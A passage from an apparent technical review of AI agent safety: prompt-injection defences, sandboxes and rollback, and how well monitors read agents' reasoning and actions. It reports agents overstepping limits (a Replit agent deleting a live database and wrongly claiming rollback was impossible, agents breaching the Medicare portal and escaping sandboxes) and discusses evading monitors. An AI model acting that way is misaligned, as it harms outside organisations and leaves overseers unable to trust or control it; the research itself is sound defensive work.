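The address is safe only because the user supplied it. If the user had asked the agent to send the schedule to whoever requested it this morning, the agent would have to take the address from an email, where the attacker could put a false one.

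The protection also depends on the agent planning before it reads untrusted text. The replanning rule that made full plans competitive in Otani and colleagues' experiment gives the model everything the agent has read so far. An attacker whose text makes a step fail could then influence the new plan, so an agent that replans this way loses the protection at the first failure. Plan mode in a coding agent has the same weakness from the start, because the agent reads the project before it plans. If a file in the project came from a stranger, any hidden instructions in it may appear in the plan as an ordinary-looking step, and the user's approval is the remaining check.

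### CaMeL

Keeping data from going where it shouldn't requires tracking where each piece came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that does this. CaMeL extends Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two language models, one that plans and never sees untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text and has no tools.

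*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, explains how the parts work together:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from an email or a web page, the interpreter asks the second model to extract it. The answer goes into a variable, and the planning model never sees it.
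4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, which record where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy and can refuse the call.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a case where the recipient's address comes from an untrusted email. The second model extracts the address, and the interpreter marks it as untrusted. The mark stays with the address when the program passes it to the email tool, so a policy can block sending private documents there or require the user's confirmation first. With a plain fixed plan, the harness would have no record that the address came from an untrusted source.

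Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as managing email and bank payments in which some of the text contains injected instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with what they call provable security, compared with 84% for the same agent without a defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), reviewing the results on that benchmark, describes CaMeL as much more secure than three lighter defences: removing tools that the task doesn't seem to need, marking untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Repeating the request takes little extra computation, but *CapLite* (2026) found that 969 of 7,432 injections (13%) still succeeded against it in tests with eight small models.

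CaMeL's security measures reduce the number of tasks it completes, and *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter the text. CaMeL also relies on a model that can write a correct program without seeing the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that this will become less of a problem as models get better at planning and writing code. That is plausible, but better programming doesn't help when the plan depends on information the planner isn't allowed to see.

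### Comparing an agent with one that can't be fooled

A benchmark shows how well an agent resists known attacks, but it can't show that a new attack would fail. A proof could, but it needs a definition of security that a useful agent can meet. The classical definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider receives depends on the user's private data. An assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times violates this requirement every time, even though the user wants it to share them.

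Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposes a comparison instead. Take the deployed agent and imagine a reference agent with the same plan and the same permission checks, whose language model never obeys untrusted text. The deployed agent is relatively secure if an attacker can't use it to learn anything that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal. More exactly, a system leaks a pair of secrets σ₁ and σ₂ if it behaves visibly differently with one than with the other when the attacker sends it the same messages. With *O* for the deployed agent and *V* for the reference, relative security requires, for every pair:

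O leaks (σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ V leaks (σ₁, σ₂)

The attacker may send different messages to *V* than to *O*. Suppose the assistant shares its user's calendar with anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker sends an email that doesn't request a meeting but tells the assistant to send the calendar, and the assistant obeys. This counts as secure, because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar by requesting a meeting. If the email also makes the assistant send a password reset code from its memory, the assistant is not secure, because no email would make the reference agent do that.

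Dongol proves that a defence meets the definition if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the harness permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call, that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing, and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection. Withdrawing the tools later isn't enough. If the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses its email tool, an injected call can go out before the tool is withdrawn.

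In the example with John, this defence would stop the attack but also prevent the agent from completing its task, which requires sending an email after reading the calendar. Under the definition, the failed task wouldn't count against the defence, because the reference agent runs under the same restriction. An agent whose harness refuses every call is perfectly secure by this standard, so evaluators have to measure task completion separately.

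Requiring the user's approval can keep the email tool available, but the approval needs to be specific. If the user permits the agent to send one email, an injected instruction can use that permission first to send private data, and the harness then blocks the reply the user intended. If the user approves the exact text and recipient, only that email can go out. An attacker who can time messages precisely might still learn something, because an injected copy of the approved email would be sent slightly early.

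The definition also reveals a gap in tags that follow only data. Suppose the program gives the second model an incoming email and the user's private notes, and asks whether the email is a meeting request. The program then replies to the sender with 1 for yes or 0 for no. Both numbers are harmless constants in the program, so either reply passes the check. But an instruction hidden in the email can make the second model answer yes only if the notes mention a merger, and the attacker then learns from the number whether they do. The reference agent's answer would depend only on the email, so the deployed agent isn't relatively secure. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to close this gap by also tagging values with the conditions they depend on, but Dongol's analysis covers only the normal mode. Dongol also notes that the CaMeL paper argues for its security from the design and doesn't prove it. The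 proof assistant Isabelle has checked Dongol's own results, including verdicts on 25 small example agents.

Relative security can count an agent as secure even when it reveals much more than the reference agent. For example, a reference agent might let the attacker guess a four-digit code once and reply whether the guess was right. For any two codes, the attacker could distinguish them with some guess, so the reference agent counts as leaking every pair. An injection can then make the deployed agent send the whole code without adding a new leak, so this case counts as secure, although the attacker learns far more than from one guess. Dongol gives a stricter version that rejects this case by fixing the reference agent's messages without regard to the secret.

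Neither version covers the false message to John, because the message leaks nothing and Dongol excludes from the definition attacks that only make the agent act wrongly. The definition also excludes agents that choose each call as they go, because without a plan fixed in advance there is no reference agent to compare them with.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Suppose a user writes, "Read John's latest email and do what he asks." The second step depends on what the email says, so a planner that isn't allowed to read it can't write that step. The request "Find out why last night's invoices are wrong and fix it" has the same problem, even with no attacker involved. The cause might be the missing date module, a changed setting or a fault in the database, and each needs a different repair.

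The planner can write a branch for each cause it foresees. The agent might restore the module if it's missing, undo the change if someone has altered the settings, and otherwise report back. An attacker can still only choose among the approved branches, but the planner has to think of them all beforehand. If each of several steps has many possible findings, the plan soon becomes too large to write, let alone for a person to check.

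Another way is to plan in stages. The agent first investigates with read-only tools, and then a second planner makes a new plan from the findings. If a finding is free text, it can contain hidden instructions that reach the second planner. A narrow format prevents that. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that has to collect this month's invoices from a folder. A separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most be wrongly counted as one. But a yes or no, or a choice from a list of known causes, is useful only if the designer knew what to ask. An unexpected finding doesn't fit the format, and for the broken invoices it may be the one that matters.

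Staged planning with read-only tools also limits what the agent can learn before it acts. Reading the code may not reveal whether the nightly billing job depends on the date module. The agent may have to remove the module and see what breaks, so it would need permission to make changes before it has a plan worth approving.

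## Giving agents room to explore without lasting effects

An agent that has to remove a date module to see what breaks can do so in a copy of the system, or in the real system if the change can be undone. The usual alternative is to ask a person before each step, but people may not review every request carefully. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one the more they saw. If people approve nearly everything, it makes sense to limit the damage a wrong step can do.

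There are six common ways to do this. The table starts with the one furthest from the real environment.

| Arrangement | What the agent works on | What it restores | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | An imitation of the environment | Everything, by starting again | Nothing, if the simulation is closed |
| Sandboxed copy | Real software and copied data | The copy | Secrets in the copied data, and anything sent over an open connection |
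| Read-only access | The real system, without permission to change it | Nothing, since nothing should change | Whatever the agent reads and later passes on |
| Checkpoint and rollback | A system whose state the harness has saved | Files and running programs | Messages, payments and requests to other services |
| Transaction | A private version of the changes, with outgoing actions on hold | Everything, until the commit | Effects of tools that the harness can't intercept |
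| Compensating action | The real system | Something close to the earlier state | Everything that happened before the repair |

### Simulations, copies and read-only access

Agents wrote programs to simulate ARC-AGI-3 games. Developers can also simulate services such as a bank or an email provider by giving agents emulated tools, which respond like the real service without contacting it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists these tools among the ways to contain an agent. An agent can repeatedly pay an emulated supplier without spending real money. But if the developer of an emulated billing service forgot that the real one depends on the date module, the emulated service will still run without it, and the agent will wrongly conclude that the module is unnecessary.

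A copy runs the real code, so such mistakes are less likely, but it may contain real passwords. If it includes a working key for the company's email service and the network is open, an agent in the copy can email real customers. Whoever makes the copy therefore has to close the network or replace the keys with fakes.

A product's sandbox may also cover only some of the agent's tools. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses that Claude Code's shell commands can reach. The agent's file tools and its connections to other services run outside the sandbox, so these limits don't apply to them.

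Read-only access to the live server can give the agent facts that the copy lacks. The agent could read the list of scheduled jobs and might find the nightly billing job without changing anything. But what it reads can still leak, because the text is now in its context and may end up in an email or a web search. Even fetching a web page sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and an address can contain data.

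### Going back to a checkpoint

If the agent needs to make changes, the harness can first save the state as a checkpoint, then restore it if the attempt goes wrong. *ToolSched* (2026), a system for running several agents on one machine, does this with containers, which are isolated sets of files and running programs. Over 1,946 commands, saving a checkpoint took 54 milliseconds on average, although the slowest took almost 30 seconds. The system rolled back nine times, and each rollback took 1.67 seconds on average. A checkpoint occupied about 600 megabytes.

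These figures give a rough idea of when checkpoints are worth the time. Let *c* be the time to save one, *p* the chance that a command needs a rollback, *r* the time a rollback takes and *L* the time a failure would waste without a checkpoint. Saving before every command is worthwhile if:

c + p · r < p · L, which is the same as L > c / p + r

With the averages from *ToolSched*, *L* must exceed about 13 seconds. The tasks took hundreds or thousands of seconds, so checkpoints were probably worthwhile even though fewer than one command in 200 needed a rollback. An agent that experiments would roll back more often, which would lower the threshold. However, the rollbacks in *ToolSched* dealt with an overloaded machine, not an agent's bad decisions.

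Some evidence suggests that agents can usually finish a task after a rollback. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compares rolling back the interrupted turn with resuming from the failure and restarting the whole task. When a tool failed late in a task, agents completed 27 of 30 goals with one version of rollback and 29 of 30 with another. Always using the first version took 6.5% more energy per successful goal than choosing the recovery method that used the least energy each time, while always restarting took 18.7% more.

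When a harness undoes an agent's exploration, it should keep a record of what the agent tried. If it reset the agent's context along with the environment and kept no such record, the agent wouldn't know what it had tried and might try it again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the environment and the agent's context but adds a memory of the earlier attempts. Students in the exploration mode of the Tower of Hanoi experiment had the same advantage, because they remembered what they had seen after the disks went back.

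Forgetting is more serious when the action reached another organisation. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers money just before a failure. The harness restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent makes the transfer again. Ordinary software would normally reuse the original reference number, so the bank could recognise the duplicate, but a language model writes a new number and the bank accepts a second payment. A rollback can also restore a permission that the agent has used up, such as a single-use token.

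The harness therefore needs a record of outside effects that survives the rollback. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives three conditions, any one of which makes it safe to repeat an action: there is evidence that the first attempt never happened, repeating the action has no further effect, or something removes duplicates. According to an industry study cited in *ACRFence*, three widely used agent frameworks had no built-in protection against duplicates.

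### Holding effects back until a check

A transaction keeps effects contained from the start. When a bank's database moves money between accounts, it either makes both the withdrawal and the deposit permanent, which is called committing them, or makes neither. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an agent's whole task.

Cordon sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent changes a file, the change goes into a private version of the project. The agent sees the date module as deleted, while everyone else still has it. Messages and requests that would change something elsewhere wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which results the agent used to produce which others. At the end it checks everything together, under this rule:

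commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here *T* is the transaction, and Cₜ stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time *t*. *E* is the set of outgoing effects, *W* the files written and *D* the files deleted. Cordon may commit only if the transaction satisfies Cₜ, the outgoing effects are still in the outbox and Cordon can still reverse the file changes.

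Checking the whole task can reveal problems that checking each step separately would miss. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is reasonable, but the message may disclose the key. Cordon tracks that the message came from the logs, so it can hold the message back even if the key no longer appears in its original form.

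To test rollback, Chen and colleagues scripted five ways for an agent to damage a project, ran 15 trials and checked whether work could continue afterwards. They compared Cordon with Git, the most common version-control software.

| Method | Median time to roll back | Median differences left over | Trials in which work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
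| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset, then deleting untracked files | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git missed untracked files, and even the most thorough method failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions. An agent that deletes the date module under version control and runs the tests can therefore restore the module and still leave the project changed.

Cordon also stopped the harmful effect in all 45 workflows that Chen and colleagues designed to include one. Adaptations of existing defences stopped 14 in time and detected five more only after they had happened. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the result is good evidence that the rules work as intended but much weaker evidence that Cordon would stop failures nobody foresaw.

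Cordon's overhead is harder to estimate. With a reviewer who approved everything, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, or 23% longer, including the wait for approval. Excluding the wait, tasks were faster with Cordon than without it because the agent called the model less often. Harmless tasks may not see that saving, since they have no long unsafe run to cut short. Cordon's own processing took 22% to 23% of the measured time excluding the wait, so it would make an otherwise identical run roughly 30% longer. On parts of two ordinary benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

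The outbox limits what an agent can learn, because nobody can reply to a message they haven't received. If the agent wants to ask the billing team whether they use the module, the question has to leave the outbox before the agent can finish exploring. Transactions therefore suit experiments on files and programs much better than experiments on people or on other companies' services. Cordon also can't reverse what happens through tools whose effects it can't observe, so it either blocks those tools or records that the agent has crossed the boundary.

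### Repairs that leave something behind

Once an agent's action has affected the outside world, only another action can remedy it. Database engineers have a design for this called a saga, in which each step of a long process has a compensating step to run if a later one fails. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes how Chang and Geng applied sagas to groups of language-model agents in 2025. Agents booking a trip this way might reserve a flight, fail to find a hotel, and then cancel the flight. But the traveller may still pay a cancellation fee, and someone else may have chosen another airline because the seat was taken.

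If the missing date module has produced wrong invoices, the agent can send corrected ones, but by then some customers may have paid the wrong amount or called a lawyer. A disclosure has no compensating action, because nobody can make a recipient forget an email.

*Always-On Agents* criticises researchers for describing rollback mechanisms while almost never measuring how well recovery works. Cordon's 15 trials are a start, but they all concerned the agent's own workspace. Nobody seems to have measured how often compensating actions satisfy the people affected.

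### Incidents on real systems

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He reported in public posts that the agent had deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, even though he had told it to make no more changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

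When asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results, "panicked" and run commands without permission. This explanation is much weaker evidence than the record of the deletion, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action will produce a plausible account whether or not it matches what caused the action. If the account is right, the agent was trying to get past an apparent fault it hadn't properly investigated. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating development databases from live ones and promising a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat.

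In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The AI Incident Database's *government of australia* listing describes an agent that was researching public spending on medicines and reportedly got past repeated access blocks, entered non-public areas and wrote files to an internal server. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government said the agent had accessed public and non-public files. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agent didn't reach individuals' medical records.

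OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that its models accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Public accounts describe the research task and the blocks. A natural inference from these facts is that the agent went past the blocks to finish its research. It's less clear whether the agent treated the blocks as prohibitions or as technical faults, and the files it wrote don't settle the question.

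The breach also had effects that deleting the agent's files from the server would not have undone. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the agent got in on 18 June, OpenAI found out in mid-August, and the company's email reached a public government inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The agency then had to bring in the country's cyber-intelligence service, and the prime minister had to explain the breach to the public.

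OpenAI had disclosed another case in July. Several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then accessed the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* summarises the disclosure, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The setting suggests that OpenAI's models were still pursuing the test's goal, but the breakout alone doesn't establish that.

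Anthropic eventually found four incidents, all during security tests, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Attacking a computer in a closed simulation is a legitimate exercise, but these attacks harmed outsiders because the simulation wasn't closed. The record of what the models had been told makes their actions easier to interpret, though what they believed at each step still has to be inferred.

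The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately turned on internet access for a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that were outside the test's scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer turns on internet access by default in such tests.

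### How often models cross a sandbox boundary

Incidents can't show how often agents cross a boundary, because nobody knows how many had the opportunity. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic built to measure this. The agent gets a routine software task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness. Something that would help, such as a password or a file, is just outside the sandbox, and nobody tells the agent that it may leave. The test has 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, some of which add pressure, such as a deadline. The weak sandboxes run inside a secure one, so an escape harms nobody.

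The best-known figures on how often a model used something from outside the sandbox come from a separate set of more than 1,800 scenarios (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*). Siren's strictest measure counts only uses that no reasonable reading of the task would allow.

| Model | Used outside material (separate test) | Used it without any reasonable permission (Siren) |
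|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | not reported | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The range in the last three rows is for the newer models as a group. These models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of Siren's scenarios, but they mostly looked at the material and left it alone. That is an improvement, though looking at confidential files isn't harmless.

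Removing deadlines and warnings about costs changed how often the models reached outside by at most six percentage points. Instructions that granted wide powers over the computer, or asked for a thorough search and a list of the places covered, had a larger effect. Without them, the rate was 23 to 26 points lower in five of the six models. A developer who asks an agent to explore more thoroughly may therefore also be encouraging it to test its boundaries.

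When the prompt named the type of sandbox and gave six clear rules, including one to stop and report if the task needed something the agent didn't have, the models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. A tool for reporting weaknesses lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points, apparently because it gave the agent an alternative to exploiting the weakness or abandoning the task. With the rules, the reporting tool and an automatic check on each action, the models reached outside the sandbox in at most 3.7% of scenarios.

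These rates aren't forecasts for ordinary use, because the scenarios were deliberately tempting and the models ran without the safeguards of released products. The newer models may have behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested. In a different audit, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The eight-point increase seems too small to explain most of the improvement, though a password left just outside a broken sandbox may be easier to recognise as a test than the average audit scenario.

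### Permissions for exploring and for committing

An agent's permissions should depend on where a step happens and what can get out of that environment, not on whether the agent is exploring. The harness can't reliably detect exploration, as the errors of Sun and colleagues' labelling model showed, and an agent could describe almost any step as an experiment.

Permissions for exploring and committing can sensibly differ most when the agent explores in a closed copy with fake keys. There, it can do nearly anything without asking, including deleting files, installing software and repeatedly breaking the project. Committing should require approval of the exact changes and messages, as with the approved email in Dongol's analysis.

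An agent shouldn't get broader permission to send messages, spend money or use other people's credentials just because it is exploring, since a rollback can't undo the effects. The same applies to getting past an access block. The Medicare agent could have reported the block and asked whether it was allowed to continue, and it would have learned more from the answer than it did by breaking in.

The risk of letting an agent read depends on what it can read and whether it can send information out. An agent with no way to send anything out can safely read a good deal, and one with an open internet connection can safely work from public documents. Giving the same agent both private files and an open connection is much riskier, even if it can't change any files.

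Some questions can be answered only by experimenting on the live system. Each experiment is a small commitment, and the person approving it should know which customers it affects, how long it lasts and who will reverse it. A less disruptive experiment is often enough. For example, to find out whether anything needs the date module, the programmer could have the live server record every use of it for one night. The billing job would appear in the record the next morning, and every invoice would still be correct. A monthly job could take up to a month to appear, and the agent would have to leave the module in place until then.

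## What a monitor can learn from thoughts and from actions

Some steps have to happen on a live system, where no sandbox can contain a mistake, so they need a monitor. The monitor may be a person, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now commonly another language model, which reads the agent's actions, its reasoning or both. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

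### What there is to read, and when

A warning prevents harm only if it comes before the damaging step and the harness waits for it.

| What the monitor reads | When it is available | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Before the action it leads to | The purpose of a step and the options the agent rejected | The trace may leave out or misstate the reason |
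| Notes and plans | Before the steps they describe | What the agent believes and intends | Agents often depart from their plans |
| Exploratory actions | Before the agent commits to anything, though they can do harm themselves | What the agent is trying to find out | An honest check and the start of a break-in can use the same command |
| Committing actions | Just before the effect, if the harness holds the call; otherwise afterwards | What will change | There is little time left to judge |
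| Internal activations | While the model computes, before it writes | Things the model never puts into words | The reading may be wrong, and few people have access |

Suppose an agent is going to delete the date module from the live server. Someone reading its reasoning can find out while the agent is still considering the deletion. Someone who sees only tool calls finds out when the agent issues the delete command, which is early enough to stop the deletion if the harness holds the command before running it. If the only check is a person reading the server's log the next morning, they find out after the invoices have gone wrong.

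Activations are the numbers a network computes internally. Researchers have read a Sokoban network's planned moves from them, and cheema describes how Anthropic uses similar readings to audit its language models. But an outside monitor usually can't see the activations or the full reasoning. ARC Prize, for example, couldn't read the private reasoning that GPT-6 Astra kept between moves.

### Comparing the two kinds of monitor

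OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, that test how well a monitor can work out what a model did and why. In some, the researchers change one thing in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. In others, a problem can be solved in only a few ways, as when a proof needs one of a few particular theorems, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used. The rest concern a property of the result that researchers can check separately, such as whether a programming agent cheated.

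In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models were also easier to monitor when they thought for longer. Both kinds of monitor improved with more computing time, but those that could read the reasoning improved faster. However, the reasoning revealed very little on a task that tested whether a model was bending its judgement to please the user.

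The comparison favours reasoning partly because many of the evaluations test whether a monitor can tell why a model gave an answer, and an answer that relied on a hint can look exactly like one that didn't. A monitor that has to stop an agent from deleting a database has an easier task, because it can see from the command what will happen. The results are therefore better evidence about detecting motives and shortcuts than about how much reasoning adds when the harmful action is obvious.

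To score a monitor, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on this work, use a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = TPR · TNR

TPR is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of other cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags 90% of the cheating and 5% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags everything has a TNR of zero, so it scores zero.

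Chance can distort a monitor's score. In one OpenAI training run, monitors seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the drop to noise. The researchers had the model attempt each question 30 times with a prompt meant to induce sandbagging and 30 times without it, and kept the questions on which it did worse with the prompt. Late in training, the prompt had almost no effect, but the model still did worse with it on many questions by chance. The monitor then lost points for failing to detect sandbagging that hadn't happened. The researchers now use 60% of the attempts to choose the questions and the rest to compute the score. With this method, too few questions remained late in the run to report any score.

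Guan and colleagues also explain why they don't require a trace to record everything the model computes. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can do basic multiplication can still follow the incomplete trace.

### Legibility and coverage

These evaluations need a known fact about the model's behaviour to test the monitor against. Grading the traces directly takes less work. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores traces from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains all the steps the person would need to reach the same answer. A trace can score high on either measure and low on the other. For example, a proof in an unfamiliar language can have full coverage but low legibility.

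Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the traces. To check its grading, the researchers damaged good traces in known ways. Legibility scores fell when they replaced words with nonsense or encoded the text, and coverage scores fell when they removed paragraphs or an important step. They then graded five models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle benchmarks, using only correct answers because a confused trace from a failed attempt would reflect the model's ability more than its openness. Legibility ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and coverage from 95.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of DeepSeek-R1's traces lacked most of the calculations needed.

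High scores don't establish that the text produced the answer, and Emmons and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They say the method measures how models reason by default, not when they have something to hide.

The method would need adapting for agents. When an agent runs a project's tests instead of working out how the files connect, part of its thinking happens outside the trace. The trace might contain only "let's see what fails". The trace's coverage would then be low, even though anyone who also read the test results could follow every step.

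### Why hard tasks should force reasoning into text

An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once. This limits how far it can reason before it has to write something down and read it back, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Emmons and colleagues draw on earlier work which found that on hard enough tasks, the written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation. If a harmful plan is hard enough to work out, the agent should therefore have to work it out in text that a monitor can read.

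How difficult a task must be before a model needs written reasoning depends on the model, and this threshold has risen quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to have a 50% success rate without written reasoning. Its rough estimate for Astra is between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test suite. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

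Many harmful actions also require hardly any reasoning. An agent can delete a live database with a single command, so the argument applies much better to elaborate plans than to careless or impulsive steps.

Even when a plan is hard, an agent only has to write out the calculations. An agent that breaks into a server may have to work out how the login system behaves, but it can do that without writing about whether it has permission. The trace may therefore show what the agent is doing without showing whether it considered the action forbidden.

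An agent can also make a hard task easier by acting. It can run a test, save the result in a file and use the file in the next step, so that no single step takes much thought. A monitor would then find little in the reasoning trace, but it could learn from the tests and the file if it read them together.

### Models that do more between words

Some newer models loosen the limit on unwritten reasoning through their design. A looped language model passes each token through the same layers several times before it writes the next one:

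effective depth = L · T

Here *L* is the number of layers in the loop and *T* is the number of passes. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking has 48 layers and normally makes four passes, which gives an effective depth of 192. Eight passes double the effective depth to 384 without making the model larger.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, used the Ouro models to test whether more passes make the written reasoning less informative. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess, and a monitor checked whether the trace acknowledged relying on it. Some successes would have happened without the guess, so the score adjusts for them:

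R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, score = min( f / R, 1 )

Here p₀ is the model's success rate without the guess, and p₁ is its success rate with the guess. *f* is the share of successes with the guess in which the monitor detects that the model relied on it. Suppose the guess raises the success rate from 40% to 80%. At least half the successes with the guess are due to it, so *R* is 0.5. If the monitor detects reliance in 40% of those successes, the score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%. Unlike g-mean², this score does not penalize false alarms.

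The clearest drops came when the prompt also told the model not to mention the guess. These are the scores for the smaller model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking:

| Task | Four passes | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, the scores stayed roughly level. The traces didn't get consistently shorter and the models didn't perform consistently worse, so neither explains the drops. In some examples, the trace of a model with more passes described using the guess to check the model's own reasoning, or didn't mention the guess. The first kind of trace may be accurate if the model no longer needed the guess as much, and the lower score would then partly reflect a change in how the model solved the problem.

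Chance may also have contributed to the drops, because Wang and colleagues ran each question only four times, but it probably isn't the main cause. If a guess made no difference and the model was right half the time, the guess would still appear to help on about 36% of questions at any one setting. To compare different numbers of passes, they kept only the questions where the guess appeared to help at all three settings they tried, which would let through only about 5% of such questions.

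The study found no general disadvantage for looped models. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which makes two passes, averaged 81.4% under ordinary instructions, compared with 67.2% to 76.9% for six models without loops. The models differed in their training, which makes this comparison weaker than the one within the Ouro family. All the looped models were small, so the study can't settle how looping would affect a leading model. Outsiders have speculated that Astra is a looped model.

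Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that designs with hidden loops, or agents that exchange internal numbers instead of text, could rapidly make monitoring much harder. It asks AI companies to share evidence of how monitorability changes with a model's design and training. This seems reasonable, since only the companies can make these comparisons on their largest models.

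Training, as well as architecture, affects how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that models reason better without text when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Later reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its trace contains. Pachocki concludes that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. In December 2025, OpenAI had found no meaningful loss of monitorability during two large reinforcement-learning runs, but warned that larger runs might have a different effect.

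### When a harmless test looks like a violation

Exploration is hard for a monitor to judge even when all the reasoning is readable. To find out what uses the date module, an agent might list the server's scheduled jobs, open a settings file that contains a password, and briefly switch the module off. An intruder might take the same steps in the same order. In Anthropic's Siren tests, the newer models mostly looked at what was outside their sandbox and left it alone. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever a model reached outside would have been wrong about the model's intentions more than nine times in ten, though reaching outside may still be worth reporting.

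Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, of which 10 are harmful, and the monitor catches 9 of them. Another 3,000 steps are harmless exploration, and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of these because they look suspicious. It wrongly flags 1% of the remaining 6,990. The share of alerts that are real is:

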